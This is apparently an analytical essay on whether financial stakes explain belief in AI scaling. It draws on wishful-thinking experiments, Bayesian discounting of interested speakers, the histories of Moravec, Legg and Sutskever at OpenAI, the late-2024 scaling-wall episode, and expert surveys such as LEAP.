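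AI companies have more reason than brokerages to value accuracy, at least among technical staff. A company that wrongly expects a training run to succeed wastes its own money, while a brokerage can earn its fee on a share that later falls. Hong and Kubik's study of analysts probably applies better to people who raise funds or speak in public, whose longer-range forecasts take years to fail. Investors may also favor optimistic founders, but a founder's optimism is hard to separate from ability and reputation, so a similar study of founders would be difficult.

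### Audiences who want it to be true

Mayraz's students read a chart and had nobody to persuade, so the experiment is at least as relevant to investors as to the people who pitch to them. An investor who already owns AI shares is in the same position as the farmers in the experiment. Someone deciding whether to buy has no such stake yet and should judge the chart more fairly. Researchers could test whether wishful thinking is weaker among new investors than among existing ones deciding whether to invest again.

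*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a post by an investor, cites Goldman Sachs data showing that hedge funds' bets against utility companies were near their highest level in five years, apparently because some funds doubted that data centres would need so much electricity. People who hold such bets want to hear that scaling is failing. But Nvidia's shares had risen by about 800% since 2022, so bets against scaling had tended to lose money, and the optimists probably had far more of it.

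Investors may also hear few objections. *Scaling Law Skepticism*, from MBI Deep Dives, a newsletter on listed companies, reports that its writer had come across hardly any committed sceptics of scaling laws before reading an essay by the AI researcher Sara Hooker. This is one person's experience, and sceptics were not hard to find elsewhere.

The phrase "scaling law" can suggest more than the evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the regularity of these laws has led many developers and investors to use them to guide major investment decisions. The laws predict technical measures but not what customers will pay for, so an investor could predict a model's performance correctly and still lose money on it. The report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as the scaling laws implied but which OpenAI later discontinued.

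### How belief pays for the next point on the curve

People who expect AI to improve invest in it, developers spend the money on computing power, the models get better, and the improvement encourages more investment. Whitfill and colleagues built a web tool that models part of this loop. A user enters spending in dollars over time, and the tool projects how METR's time horizon would change, assuming that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate.

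Their model can be written as

g_Y = θ·(1 + s)·g_C

where g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon and g_C is that of computing power. The direct effect of computing power, with algorithms held fixed, is θ. The term s is the growth in algorithms that comes with each unit of growth in computing power, because researchers need computing power for experiments. If s were 1, half of the gain from extra spending would come through better algorithms. A loss of investor confidence would then slow research as well as shrink training runs.

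Investors who predicted in 2023 that AI would keep improving were right, partly because they and others paid for the chips that helped developers train better models. This feedback between investment and results was weaker in the telecom boom, when laying more fibre did not make internet traffic double every 100 days.

Customers could break the loop by spending too little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that if revenue from scaling is limited or grows too slowly, the leading companies' computing advantage over cheaper models may shrink. Storm goes further, saying the revenue will never justify the spending, but some of the figures behind Storm's claim are unreliable. For example, Storm puts the 5% of OpenAI's users who pay at about 4 million, but 5% of the 800 million weekly users mentioned in the same article is 40 million.

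Lenders could also break it. Storm cites a JPMorgan projection that data centres would need around $700 billion in funding in 2026, which the largest technology companies' cash flow and the high-grade bond market could probably supply. By 2030 they would need over $1.4 trillion a year, which is more than those sources could provide at the time of the projection.

Some AI companies also invest in their own customers. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns about 5% of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that buys its chips and has OpenAI as both a customer and a shareholder. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because part of a seller's revenue is money that it invested in the buyer. They also make the companies financially dependent on each other, so a loss of confidence in one could quickly reduce spending by the others. But the chips still train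 models, and these deals alone do not raise a performance curve measured by outsiders.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

A listener can allow for a speaker's interests without deciding whether the speaker is sincere. What matters is how much more likely the speaker is to say "scaling continues" if it is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

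Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that scaling will continue. A speaker with a financial stake would have a 95% chance of saying it will continue if that were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. For a speaker with no stake, the chances would be 80% and 30%.

| Speaker | Ratio of the two probabilities | Belief after hearing "scaling continues" | Belief if the speaker does not say it |
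|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Disinterested | 2.67 | 73% | 22% |

The claim moves the listener by only four points when the speaker has a stake in it, and by 23 when the speaker has none. But if a speaker with a stake declines to make the claim, the listener should take that at least as seriously as if the speaker had none. An AI executive who admits that a large training run disappointed deserves close attention.

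Hearing a claim repeated adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten speakers with a financial stake had each reached their view independently, hearing all ten would raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 85%. If they had all copied one another, it should stay at 54%, the level after hearing one. Companies that invest in each other and read the same charts are probably much closer to the second case.

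Mayraz's results suggest that wishful thinking alone would not make speakers as uninformative as the interested speaker in the table's example. About 63% of farmers and 38% of bakers made predictions above the median, so even opposite stakes changed that share by only about 25 percentage points. The interested speaker in the table is 50 points more likely than the disinterested one to say "scaling continues" when it is false. Larger stakes, deliberate salesmanship, or a company's choice of whom to put in front of investors might account for some of the difference.

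The discount applies to a speaker's word, not to evidence that a listener can check. When outsiders test a model that a company has released, their results count in full. Figures that only the company could have produced fall in between, and the listener should ask whether it would have published disappointing ones.

### Hooker's simple formula

Critics of scaling can have financial interests too. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers backing other approaches, such as AI that learns a model of the world. If such a critic had a 95% chance of saying "scaling is failing" when it is and an 80% chance when it isn't, hearing the claim should lower someone's belief that scaling is working from 50% to only 46%.

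Sara Hooker's argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* is partly about money. The essay describes the industry's approach as "a painfully simple formula" of adding computing power and data. Part of the formula's appeal is that it suits capital planning. A manager can tell the board how many chips to buy and roughly what they will deliver, but nobody can promise a new idea by a given date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the same appeal for engineers, noting that developers forecast large training runs from small ones so that they can budget in advance.

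A company that spends billions on chips has good reason to value predictability, so this account plausibly explains why money goes to scaling even when other research might achieve more per dollar. It is less convincing about why people believe in scaling, because a formula is useful for planning only if its predictions are roughly right.

Sara Hooker has a commercial interest in the view that bigger AI models are not always better. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes Hooker's new company, Adaption Labs, as a bet on smaller, smarter models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questioned whether bigger is always better before that investment. But Hooker had a commercial interest then too, having written the essay while at Cohere, an AI company with far less computing power than the largest ones.

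Readers can check much of Hooker's evidence. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's own laboratory at Cohere, beats BLOOM 176B though it has only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Hooker also finds that small models on a public leaderboard increasingly beat larger ones.

These comparisons show that size alone is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence about whether extra computing power helps, since the smaller models are newer and benefit from better methods and data. Training a small model can also take a lot of computing power if its developers use enough text. A fairer test would compare small and large models trained with the same methods in the same year.

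## Who believed in scaling, when, and what they stood to gain

If money explains why people believe in AI scaling, few people should have believed in it before anyone could profit from it, and people should have changed their minds when their stakes changed. Old papers, blog posts and emails make it possible to check both predictions for a handful of well-known people. That is too few people to settle how much money matters in general, but the dates rule out some of the simpler explanations.

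### Believers before there was money in it

The roboticist Hans Moravec began arguing in the early 1970s that AI researchers needed far faster computers. He was then a student working on computer vision, and the mainframe he used was too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating that a machine would need about a trillion operations a second to match the brain. AI researchers' computers ran at a million operations a second and had not become faster for 20 years, so the estimate struck people as "horribly pessimistic". Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

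Moravec also extrapolated from a chart. In 1974 he plotted the price of a transistor, which had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and concluded that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a large enough computer in about ten years. Nobody funded such a project, and he moved the date back. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. A vision program needed about a billion instructions a second to do the work of a human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. He projected from past trends that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

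In the 1998 paper, Moravec also claimed that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, which is close to a belief in continued scaling. But he thought AI would have to wait for prices to fall, because nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available.

A researcher who wants a bigger computer has some reason to say that computing power matters. But this view put Moravec at odds with his own adviser and offered little financial reward for decades. In 2003, about 30 years after first making the argument, he co-founded Seegrid, which makes self-driving industrial vehicles.

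Shane Legg was publishing forecasts of human-level AI before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. Legg had been naming 2025 for the previous ten years, so he is unlikely to have chosen the date to pitch a company. In reply to a reader, he added that most researchers he knew who were working towards human-level AI kept it out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank", so the belief was then more likely to damage a career than to advance one.

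Legg was not quite a believer in scaling, though. He extended a 50-year chart of supercomputer speeds and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and that faster computers would help them search.

The first broad measurements of scaling came from Baidu, a Chinese technology firm. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues there showed that more data and computing power improved AI systems by predictable amounts, whether the systems handled images, speech or text, as TIME recounts. Baidu could profit from better AI, so its researchers had an interest in the result. But others could repeat their published measurements, and OpenAI found the same kind of trend in 2020.

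The pseudonymous independent writer Gwern is the clearest case of someone persuaded by results. Gwern was highly sceptical of scaling in the 2000s, and later thought that the curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on the trend. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that the believers had been right, and named Moravec, Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among them.

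Gwern drew up that list after GPT-3 had succeeded, and it leaves out people who were equally sure of some other idea in 2010 and turned out to be wrong. The list is good evidence that belief sometimes came before profit, but it cannot show how often early enthusiasts are right. It also groups together people with different beliefs, since Legg had given algorithms more weight than computing power.

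### How OpenAI came to need billions

Sutskever changed his mind between early 2016 and mid-2017, according to internal emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. In February 2016 Sutskever, then OpenAI's research chief, told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He thought large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he credited 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

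He explained that a large cluster had previously let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of chips, so a laboratory could run a single experiment 100 times as large in about the same time. In July 2017 he compared fast computers to particle accelerators, which physicists need for discoveries but which do not make the discoveries for them. He still thought several key ideas were missing.

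OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time. Musk had suggested pairing it with an ordinary company in November 2015, but in the published messages Sutskever and Brockman first agree that a nonprofit might no longer be right in July 2017, a month after the "95%" message. Shares in OpenAI therefore probably do not explain why Sutskever changed his mind. But he sent the "95%" message to a donor, and he also said in it that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for AI) within a month or two. OpenAI also selected the emails it released to help its case against Musk. Most likely, new evidence changed Sutskever's mind, though his new view also supported his case for more GPUs.

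In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, admitted to Musk and Sam Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return" two or three years ahead drive their decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control the company because they were happy with their planned shares. It is rare to find AI leaders admitting in private that money affected their judgment, but this admission does not concern their forecasts.

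In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that human-level AI might arrive within ten years. He wrote that those people had an appetite for making donations and a "very large appetite" for investing. By his account, the forecast attracted more interest when it came with a chance of profit.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company that could take investment (OpenAI, 2019). Its stated reason was that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so OpenAI would have to spend billions of dollars on computing. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports Altman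 saying in October that even this would be far from enough. OpenAI says Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million in all.

At OpenAI, belief in scaling came before the investors and was the main reason for seeking them. This is consistent with the explanation that people believed in scaling because of the evidence, but also with a selection effect in which believers start companies and then attract money. From 2019, OpenAI's leaders and many of its staff had a financial interest in scaling, so their later statements about it deserve less weight than what they wrote in 2017.

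Google's case counts against the view that financial incentives produce belief in scaling. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600, so Google had the most to gain if scaling worked. Yet Gwern argued in 2020 that disbelief in scaling was the reason neither Google Brain nor DeepMind, which Google owned, had built a model like GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had cost only about $5 million to train. According to Gwern, Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products, and DeepMind expected to invent the parts of an artificial brain one by one, much as Legg had suggested in 2009. OpenAI had less to lose by betting on scaling because, as Gwern pointed out, it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

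Belief in scaling spread slowly at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, Gwern recalls that researchers mostly scoffed at the GPT-3 paper, which came out a year after Microsoft's investment. Five months after the paper, by Gwern's count, no other model had more than 17 billion parameters. Altman has since said that OpenAI owed part of its success to a "religious level of belief" in scaling when others thought it heretical. Gwern's notes from 2020 support Altman's account, though founders do like to remember themselves this way.

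Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) that after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the dominant view in the technology industry was that scaling would lead to human-level AI and beyond. By then investors were paying for much larger models and the models were much better, and these changes came too close together to tell which one persuaded people. The year after Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI is the best period in which to look for an effect of money alone, and few people came to believe in scaling that year. But the investment gave researchers elsewhere no stake in the idea, so this is only weak evidence against the financial explanation.

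### The reversal of late 2024

In November 2024 the technology site The Information reported that an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, raising doubts inside the company about further progress. Reuters and Bloomberg followed within days, and the three reports together described problems with new models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said that extra computing power was no longer bringing the same improvements.

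Sutskever's comment to Reuters drew the most attention. He had left OpenAI earlier that year to start Safe Superintelligence, and he now called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said everyone was looking for the next thing.

The companies mostly denied that anything was wrong. Anthropic told TIME it had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws", and Altman posted "there is no wall". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said people had found reasons to expect a plateau at every stage, and that he had seen them proved wrong often enough to think scaling would probably continue. He also said that if Anthropic could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". He declined to give a date for the promised update to Opus, then Anthropic's largest model.

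Anthropic could truthfully report no deviation from the scaling laws even though OpenAI's staff were disappointed, because a scaling law predicts loss, whereas people who try a new model want to know what it can do. Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, gave TIME another reason for the disappointment. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought they had expected too much, such as a model that could already write a PhD thesis. GPT-4 used about 100 times the computing power of GPT-3 and came out 33 months after it, but only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would need up to a million GPUs, more than any cluster then had, so nobody had yet tried an increase that large.

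Narayanan and colleagues took the episode as a reason to stop deferring to insiders. Insiders do see unreleased models, they argued, but several companies were so close together that this put insiders at most a few months ahead of the public, which is little help with a three-year forecast. They also argued that technical skill matters less than people think, because AI forecasts are mostly crude extrapolation and depend on business conditions too. Industry leaders had also been far too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. Insiders have a commercial interest in what they predict, which Narayanan and colleagues thought outweighed their small advantages.

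Sutskever was their main example. He had an incentive to talk up scaling at OpenAI, which needed to raise money. At Safe Superintelligence, he had to persuade investors that a company with much less capital could compete, which would be easier if scaling had stopped working. They explained the industry's change of tone similarly. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years earlier, so it was getting harder to claim that its successors were just a little late. Once one company had admitted to problems, the others could too. OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, also let companies save face by saying they were moving to a different kind of scaling.

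The essay calls it premature to declare model scaling dead. A company might have held back a larger model because training had failed for technical reasons, because the model was barely better than GPT-4, or because engineers were still trying to improve it, and outsiders could not tell which.

Their advice about deference is sound for forecasts several years ahead, but it goes too far for questions about the present. OpenAI's staff knew about Orion before any journalist did, and outsiders had to wait until November 2026 for OpenAI's record of pretraining loss.

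### Explaining every statement

The argument about Sutskever is plausible, but it would have been just as easy to make if he had said the opposite. Had he told Reuters that scaling was working as well as ever, critics could have replied that he needed investors to buy him chips. The same is true of other statements in the record:

| Statement | How it served the speaker | How the opposite could have served them |
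|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, February 2016: clusters matter less than ideas | OpenAI had strong researchers and far fewer chips than Google | It would have supported a request for more hardware |
| Sutskever, June 2017: big experiments bring 95% of progress | It supported a request for ten times as many GPUs | It would have reassured donors that a small laboratory could compete with Google |
| Altman, November 2024: there is no wall | OpenAI needed investors to expect further gains | It would have excused Orion and drawn attention to o1 |
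| Sutskever, November 2024: the age of scaling is over | Safe Superintelligence had less computing power than its rivals | It would have helped the company raise money for chips |

The financial explanation is testable only if we specify in advance what a person's interests would lead them to say. Otherwise it fits whatever they say. One version is that people with more computing power than their rivals praise scaling and people with less play it down. This fits Altman and Sutskever in 2024, but it fails for OpenAI in 2017, with its 600 GPUs, and for Google in 2020. Another version is that people praise scaling when they are raising money. This fits OpenAI from 2017 to 2019, but not Safe Superintelligence, which was raising money while its founder said the age of scaling had ended.

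Timing doesn't show whether Sutskever's view changed because of his stake or the public evidence either, since he launched the new company in June 2024 and the news about Orion came out that November. His view may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. He told Reuters that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever, and in 2016 and 2017 he had already written that important ideas were missing. Later events gave some support to both sides, since AI kept improving after 2024 but OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved until 2026.

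The experiments on wishful thinking suggest that interests do affect what people believe, but a critic can't show the effect by picking one person and finding a motive afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues suggested a better approach, a systematic study of every AI prediction that prominent insiders made over ten years. One team could record what each speaker stood to gain at the time, and a second team could score the predictions without seeing those notes. The results could then count against the financial explanation, so a favorable result would be evidence for it.

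### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics have interests too, and the same caution applies to explaining away their claims. Gary Marcus told TIME in November 2024 that the companies had hit a wall. He had just published *Taming Silicon Valley*, and critics of the industry sell more books when it struggles. But he had been warning of a wall since 2022, and he conceded that he had not known when it would come and that there had been some more progress before it did. His statement added little to the news reports, mainly because he would probably have said the same after any bad month for AI.

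Narayanan and Kapoor also had a book out, *AI Snake Oil*, published in September 2024. They and their co-author were academics at Princeton, and their essay lists among the benefits of an end to model scaling that academic researchers could compete with big companies on fairly even terms. A reader who applied their own rule strictly would have to discount the essay, but it would be fairer to give the rest of what they say more credence because they turned down an easy chance to declare scaling dead.

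Other sceptics have companies. Sara Hooker's start-up is built on the idea that smaller models will succeed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, is well known for doubting that language models will lead to human-level AI, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Academic standing can matter as much as money. McCarthy was a theorist, and in the 1970s he believed that progress in AI depended on better theory.

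Gwern made much the same accusation in 2020 that Narayanan and colleagues made in 2024, but against the other side. Gwern wrote that AI researchers mainly wanted to protect the status quo, calm the public and stay respectable. Their reassurances about AI were therefore worthless, Gwern argued, because they would have offered them whether or not scaling worked. Some probably would have, but both accusations assume that everyone in a group has the same motives, and neither establishes whether scaling works.

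### Giving up shares and asking to slow down

Statements that cost the speaker money are harder to explain by self-interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back, but he could not count on that when he refused. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars, and said the company was "gambling with our lives".

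*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) came out in October, after leaders of AI companies had begun to call for a coordinated slowdown. Scott Alexander wrote it in response to commentators who saw this as a trick. He describes three cynical readings. The first is that warnings are a form of advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone must be good enough for office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third, and most popular, is that the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which governments decide that only a few large, well-connected companies can be trusted with something so dangerous.

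Alexander replies that experts with no company are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. His best evidence concerns Amodei, who debated the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept replying, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers correctly, Amodei and Brockman wanted quite different things from OpenAI, although both were leaders there and had similar things to gain.

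The early dates show that Amodei did not invent the worry to sell shares in Anthropic. They are weaker evidence against a milder version of the cynical view, in which a company's leaders sincerely believe in the danger and also benefit commercially from talking about it. Alexander observes that the warnings have recently become much more dire. That could be because AI has become much more capable, but a 2013 debate is not evidence of how a company decides what to publicise in 2026.

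Calling for everyone to slow down also takes less sacrifice than giving up shares. If rivals agree, the company keeps its position, and if they refuse, it has lost little by asking. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, finds it alarming that people who think AI might be able to destroy the world within three years are still building it at full speed. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that such people should resign and explain their fears to the media and governments. Alexander opposes it. He would prefer the more careful companies to get ahead and use their lead to make AI safer before releasing it. Buterin answers that, in practice, this is hardly different from racing because you believe your own side should win.

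This dispute is about danger and bears on scaling only indirectly. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within a few years must also expect it to become much more capable, so Kokotajlo and Coxon presumably believed in rapid progress strongly enough to act on it at their own expense. Their actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders only say what raises money, but they don't show that the two were right or that they thought scaling alone would be enough. Amodei's fears in 2013 are even weaker evidence of a belief in scaling, because people had worried about superintelligence long before anyone measured a scaling law.

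It is hard to tell how much even the people who gave up AI company shares sacrificed. The shares should be worth most if progress continues, so those who expected it to continue believed they were giving up a great deal. But Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and anyone who believes that has less reason to value money in the 2030s. People who resign in public may also gain attention and influence that depend on their warnings being taken seriously. They are also a selected group, since an employee who quietly decided that scaling was overrated and changed jobs would not appear in Alexander's essay.

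A cynic could also suspect the calls for a slowdown, since a company that expected its models to stall might welcome a pause that hid the stall. OpenAI's published figures, which show pretraining loss falling faster in 2026 than before, are some evidence against this in OpenAI's case.

### After Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, a month after Alexander's essay. Until then, most outsiders could not own the company directly. Many more people now have a financial reason to hope that scaling continues. Anthropic's leaders now gain more from optimistic forecasts, but they also risk more by exaggerating, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Its formal filings may therefore be a better guide to what it expects than its interviews are.

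A public share price also lets researchers test the claim that warnings are advertising. They could check how Anthropic's shares move relative to other technology shares on days when its leaders warn of danger or call for a slowdown. If the shares tend to fall, the warnings cost the speakers money whatever their motive, but a tendency to rise would give the cynics a better case than they had in October.

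Insiders' share sales are weak evidence of what they believe about scaling. Employees whose savings are almost all in one company have good reason to sell some shares even if they expect it to do well, and others sell to pay taxes or buy a house. Staff usually can't sell for a period after a new listing, and executives often schedule sales months ahead, so the date of a sale may not reflect what the seller had just learned. Because of similar problems, the study of mortgage bankers looked at their homes instead. Unscheduled sales by the researchers who see training results first would be more informative, especially if they sold much more than they needed to spread their risk. Even then, a sale is a judgment about the price, and someone who sells at a high price may still expect scaling to continue, only more slowly than the buyer does.

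## Surveys of the public, researchers and company staff

The statements of a few famous people can't show whether belief in scaling generally rises with a financial stake or technical training. Surveys reach far more people, but survey researchers have mostly asked when AI will reach some level of ability, and rarely whether scaling will get it there.

### Researchers on scaling itself

Two surveys did ask about scaling, but both are now old. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, surveyed 480 researchers in 2022 in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues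 would agree.

So a journalist who reported in 2022 that NLP researchers believed in scaling would have been repeating those researchers' mistaken view of each other. Perhaps the believers were more prominent, since several worked at the companies whose models were widely discussed. The statement was also so strong that someone who expected scaling to solve most of the field's problems, but not all of them, had to disagree.

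For the second survey, published in a March 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. They could still have expected AI to keep improving at its past rate. Respondents may also have differed on whether reinforcement learning counted as a current approach.

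*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on the October 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace and colleagues asked some of them to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs, and to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. The differences were modest, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

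### How much the wording matters

In the best-known result of the 2023 survey, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier the date had been 2060. When other respondents in 2023 considered the automation of every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart, yet their dates differ by 69 years, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why.

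A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by given years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

These effects are so large that a comparison between company and university researchers means little unless both groups answered the same question. A chief executive's remark about "AGI in a few years" and a survey date of 2047 could differ by decades just because their definitions differ. Using the same wording for everyone, Grace and colleagues did find that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. A financial stake does not obviously explain this gap.

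About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. In a discussion of AI Impacts' summary of the results, one critic argued that with so low a rate, a serious bias in who answers can't be ruled out. Another commenter replied that the largest differences in response rates between groups, such as academic and industry researchers, were only about 1.5-fold. Even with that difference, if 40% of a field believed in scaling and believers were 1.5 times as likely to respond, they would make up 50% of respondents. People who think AI has no future are also less likely to become AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues list among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

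AI Impacts released the results of the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The answers were about two years old by then, a long time given that the 50% date had moved 13 years in a single year.

### Company staff against professors

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers a better test of the effect of financial stake, because its members answer identical questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started it in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Questions in the first three rounds included how many working hours AI would assist with by 2030 and how well it would do on very hard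 mathematics problems.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups, although the industry group should have expected faster progress if money drove belief. They compared every pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of those 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, but where they worked did little to predict their views.

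This is the best survey evidence against a large effect of financial stake on belief among experts, but it is weaker than it looks because the "industry" group includes many people with no great stake in scaling. Only 20 of the 76 people in that group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. By a standard approximation, a comparison of those 20 with the 76 computer scientists would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. If staff at the leading companies were moderately more optimistic than professors, the comparison would probably not detect it.

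Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest a divide between the leading companies and universities over AI that could do AI research. Academics described a sceptical culture, formed by decades of unfulfilled promises and by peer review, which rewards criticism. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Company researchers described strong commercial incentives and first-hand experience of accelerating progress. People who agree to a long interview about an intelligence explosion may not be typical of either group, but the study shows that the two groups differ in culture, incentives and experience all at once.

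### The gap between experts and company leaders

LEAP's experts disagree much more with the leaders of AI companies than with one another. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a forecast later than this range in August 2025, when he said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end.

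The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates that the panel itself gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, more than 20 years after most of the leaders' dates. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century would move the date by which the chance reaches 50% to somewhere in the 2050s.

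Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Altman gave no such criteria with his forecast. Definitions can't explain all of the gap, however. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030.

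Ordinary industry staff also have an interest in AI doing well, and some see unreleased models, yet their forecasts are closer to the professors' than to those of their chief executives. The chief executives may be more optimistic because they own far larger stakes, because they have to raise money, or because only an unusual optimist founds such a company. There are also few of them, and people notice the ones who make bold predictions. The boldest few would look more optimistic than the median of 339 people even if the two groups had the same range of opinion.

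### What the panel's 23% measured

According to the first version of the LEAP report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI collapses years of research into days and outcompetes any human software engineer. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description.

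An example adapted from titotal's shows why this matters. Say an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share choosing "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

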